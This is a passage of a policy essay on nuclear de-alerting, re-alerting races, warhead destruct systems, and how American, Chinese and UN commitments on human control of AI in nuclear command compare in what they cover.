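or about one alarm in 230 years. De-alerting proposals that add days therefore add more than false alarms alone require. The extra time mostly helps diplomats, and it protects against a hasty decision of any kind.

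The vulnerability of silos is again an objection to taking missiles off alert, since a missile that needs a day of work before launch cannot be fired in time to escape an attack. The Pentagon added a second objection in 2018, when it defended keeping its silo missiles on alert, arguing that a crisis could set off a race to return missiles to alert. Each side would see the other's crews at work, hurry its own, and fear that whoever finished first would strike.

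A simple model shows when that fear is justified. Suppose that both sides need the same time $\tau$ to restore their missiles. One starts in secret, and the other notices after a time $\delta$ and follows. If the missiles fly for a time $F$, the cheater's first ones could land at $\tau+F$, and the other side is ready at $\delta+\tau$. It is ready before they land if

$$\delta+\tau<\tau+F,\qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad \delta<F.$$

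If both sides need the same time to restore their missiles, the outcome depends on whether one side notices the other's cheating within about half an hour. Weekly inspections would be useless for this, but sensors on silo lids might be good enough. A side that needed an hour longer than its rival would restore its missiles too late even if it noticed the cheating immediately.

Winning a race to re-alert missiles by a few minutes adds little safety, because the slower side would then have to launch on warning after all. It is better for both sides to keep some submarines hidden at sea with working missiles. Neither side could then disarm the other by re-alerting first, so neither would have a strong reason to hurry. De-alerting therefore looks reasonable for silo missiles but much riskier for a state's entire force.

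Taking missiles off alert leaves one serious gap. Governments would probably put them back on alert in a severe crisis, when a false alarm is most dangerous. This would also be real preparation that could frighten the other side.

bidt calls for agreements on alert levels and also for better exchange of early-warning information, which attacks the problem from the other end. There is a precedent. Around New Year's Day 2000, when engineers feared that old software would misread the date, Russian and American officers sat together in Colorado and watched the American warning data. The two governments agreed later that year to set up a permanent centre, but they never opened it. Sharing data reveals something about what the sensors can see, and in a crisis each side might suspect the other of feeding it false reassurance. But it would have helped with the Norwegian research rocket of 1995, since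 a second country's satellites could have confirmed where the rocket came from.

### Destroying missiles after launch

A destruct system, like the explosives on test missiles, would give people a last chance to destroy a missile launched by mistake while it is still in flight.

Blair's timetable shows how valuable that chance could be. If the alarm was false, everybody would know about 30 minutes after the supposed Russian launch, when the warheads were due and nothing exploded. The first American warheads would land at least 20 minutes later. But explosives on the rocket wouldn't help by then, because the warhead separates from the rocket a few minutes after launch. To use those 20 minutes, engineers would have to put a receiver and a disabling device in each warhead, and provide transmitters that could reach it in space.

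Modern cryptography answers much of the Strategic Air Command's old objection that an enemy might learn how to trigger the explosives. Each warhead could have its own random code and store only a scrambled version of it, from which nobody can work out the original. An enemy who took a warhead apart would then learn nothing useful. Guessing would almost certainly fail too, because a code of 128 binary digits has about $3.4\times10^{38}$ possible values. An enemy who tried a million a second for 28 minutes would have about a 5 in $10^{30}$ chance of succeeding.

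A spy could steal the destruct codes, which might let an enemy disarm the force from a distance. States guard launch codes against the same threat, but stolen launch codes are of little use to someone without access to the launch equipment. Splitting each destruct code between two offices would reduce the danger but also slow down the code's use.

Engineers would also have to decide what happens when the receiver picks up no signal. If the warhead continues to its target, an enemy cannot stop it by jamming the signal, but bad reception could prevent the safeguard from working. If the warhead disables itself unless a second order arrives, mistakes are much easier to undo, but jamming becomes an effective defence. No armed force is likely to accept the second arrangement.

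Two problems would remain even with perfect codes. Russian radars would see real missiles coming, and Russian leaders might retaliate before anyone had persuaded them that the missiles would not explode. Leaders who believe they can take a launch back may also order one more readily. If the device works with probability $s$ and its existence makes a mistaken launch $k$ times as likely, the chance that a mistaken strike lands changes by a factor of

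$$k(1-s).$$

A device that works 90% of the time would therefore do net harm if it made leaders more than ten times as ready to launch. That seems unlikely, but the retaliation problem remains whatever the value of $k$. A destruct system is worth having against an accidental launch of one or a few missiles, because an opponent might wait before retaliating. It is much less useful against a full launch on a false warning.

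### American rules on human control

The 2022 posture review set the American policy of keeping a human in the loop. As usually quoted, the policy applies to all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions to begin or end the use of nuclear weapons. Because this wording includes "informing", the policy extends human control to at least part of the warning process.

The US commitment to human control also continued after a change of president. In October 2025, France delivered a joint statement at the United Nations for itself, Britain and the United States. In that statement, published as France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), they repeated their commitment to human control of all critical actions for "informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use.

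Section 1638 of the defence act that Congress passed in December 2024 is worded more narrowly. According to the text in *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment*, a commentary by the Washington advocacy group Center for AI Policy, AI should not compromise the working of the weapons, the checking of messages from commanders, or the rule that carrying out the president's decisions on nuclear use requires "positive human actions". The text does not include the word "informing". Encode, a campaign group whose members helped to develop the section, says in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that the policy allows AI in early warning and strategic communications.

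The section has little legal force. AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists it as enacted by Congress but gives its title as a "sense of Congress", which expresses legislators' opinion. The 1987 ban on defences that fire at rising missiles without a human decision was stricter, but it covered only interceptors.

### International commitments

President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping made the first joint American and Chinese statement on the subject in Lima on November 16, 2024, affirming the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The statement still allows AI a great deal of influence, since a president who launches because an AI system has reported an attack has still made the decision. People often overstate what the two leaders agreed to. Chatham House writes that they agreed to keep AI out of launch decisions, and Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance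 DOD’s AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) equates their agreement with the "positive human action" in the American law.

The broadest text is the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), adopted as resolution 80/23 on December 1. Mexico proposed it, according to Reaching Critical Will's newsletter on disarmament talks, *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. In the resolution, member states demand human control and oversight of the command, control and communications systems themselves, whether or not these include AI. They also urge nuclear states to publish policies under which no such system may "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use, and to explain how they carry out those policies. The preamble lists shortened response times, automation bias and AI "hallucinations" among the dangers.

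The General Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the opponents: Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, Britain and the United States. Six of the world's nine nuclear-armed states voted against it. The committee vote had been 115 to 8, also with 44 abstentions. Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding, even on the states that vote for them.

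France, Britain and the United States said the resolution did not sufficiently reflect AI's potential benefits. This objection is odd because the text mentions AI's possible uses in verifying disarmament and does not forbid AI in command systems. The American government may also have had a broader motive. Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that the government opposed a companion resolution on military AI because it feared a "global governance regime" for the technology, though it had supported a similar resolution a year earlier.

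Russia's position is the largest gap. The resolution's preamble cites pledges by China, the United States, France and Britain, but none by Russia, which has Perimeter.

American and Chinese officials returned to the subject in September 2026, when Xi visited Washington. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the results, which include a regular dialogue on AI, a channel for reporting AI incidents, and an agreement between the two militaries to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". None of this restricts software, but a working channel could help to explain a puzzling alert.

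Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made with "SI", the administration's abbreviation for "super intelligence". Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two narrower versions from the same interview, covering only "major military actions" or the launch of a "major military operation".

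No written statement released after the talks mentions the understanding. Xinhua's account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), quotes Xi as saying that the two countries should ensure AI "always remains under human control", but it mentions no agreement on military decisions. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the arrangement will work. The public evidence for an agreement is therefore one American official's spoken account. The official probably did not invent it, since it fits what Xi said, but nobody outside the talks can tell what either president thinks he promised.

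### What the wording covers

Most of these commitments concern the decision to use nuclear weapons, but response software can do a lot of harm before anyone reaches that decision.

| Commitment | What people must control | Assessing a warning | Putting forces on alert | Firing interceptors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US policy, 2022 | Critical actions that inform or execute the president's decisions on nuclear use | Covered, where critical | Probably not covered | Not covered |
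| US defence act, 2024 | Execution of the president's decisions | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| UN resolution, 2025 | Nuclear command, control and communications systems | Probably covered | Probably covered | Probably not covered |
| Trump and Xi, 2026, as Bessent described it | "Any military decisions", or only "major" ones | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

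The column on alerts is the most worrying. Software that sent bomber crews to their aircraft after a false warning would break none of the first three commitments, even though it could start the spiral in which each side reacts to the other's preparations. Only the UN resolution plausibly covers such software, and Russia and the United States both voted against the resolution.

Taken literally, Bessent's broadest phrase would cover interceptors and rule out Patriot's automatic mode, which the American army is very unlikely to have given up in Shenzhen. The narrower phrases leave "major" undefined, so each side can decide for itself whether shooting at incoming missiles counts as major.

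Words such as "involved" and "oversight" are also a problem because they can describe very little human control. A person who switches on an automatic system at the start of a crisis is involved, and so is an officer who has thirty seconds to stop it. Perimeter, as Korobushin described it, could launch with every leader dead, yet it might satisfy a rule requiring human involvement because people had to activate it first.

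A more useful pledge would name the actions it covers. Governments could promise, for example, that no software will raise the readiness of nuclear forces or send a launch order until a person has checked data from a separate source and then ordered that particular step. This would slow the response to a real attack somewhat, and states would probably want to exempt short-range missile defence. Chatham House suggests a more modest start. All nuclear-armed states would adopt the Biden–Xi position, through individual declarations if they cannot agree on a joint one, and discuss AI in regular talks on strategic stability.

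A pledge about software would still be hard to verify. Inspectors can see that a warhead is not on its missile, and satellite images can show repair crews at a silo. Neither method can show whether a computer needs a human order before it acts, and programmers could change that within hours. Even full access to the code would show only what it did on the day of the inspection. Such a pledge is therefore useful mainly within the state that makes it, where engineers can treat it as a design requirement and officers can cite it when refusing a system that violates it. A rival that wants a commitment it can verify has to ask for physical measures, such as storing warheads apart from missiles or putting sensors on silo lids.
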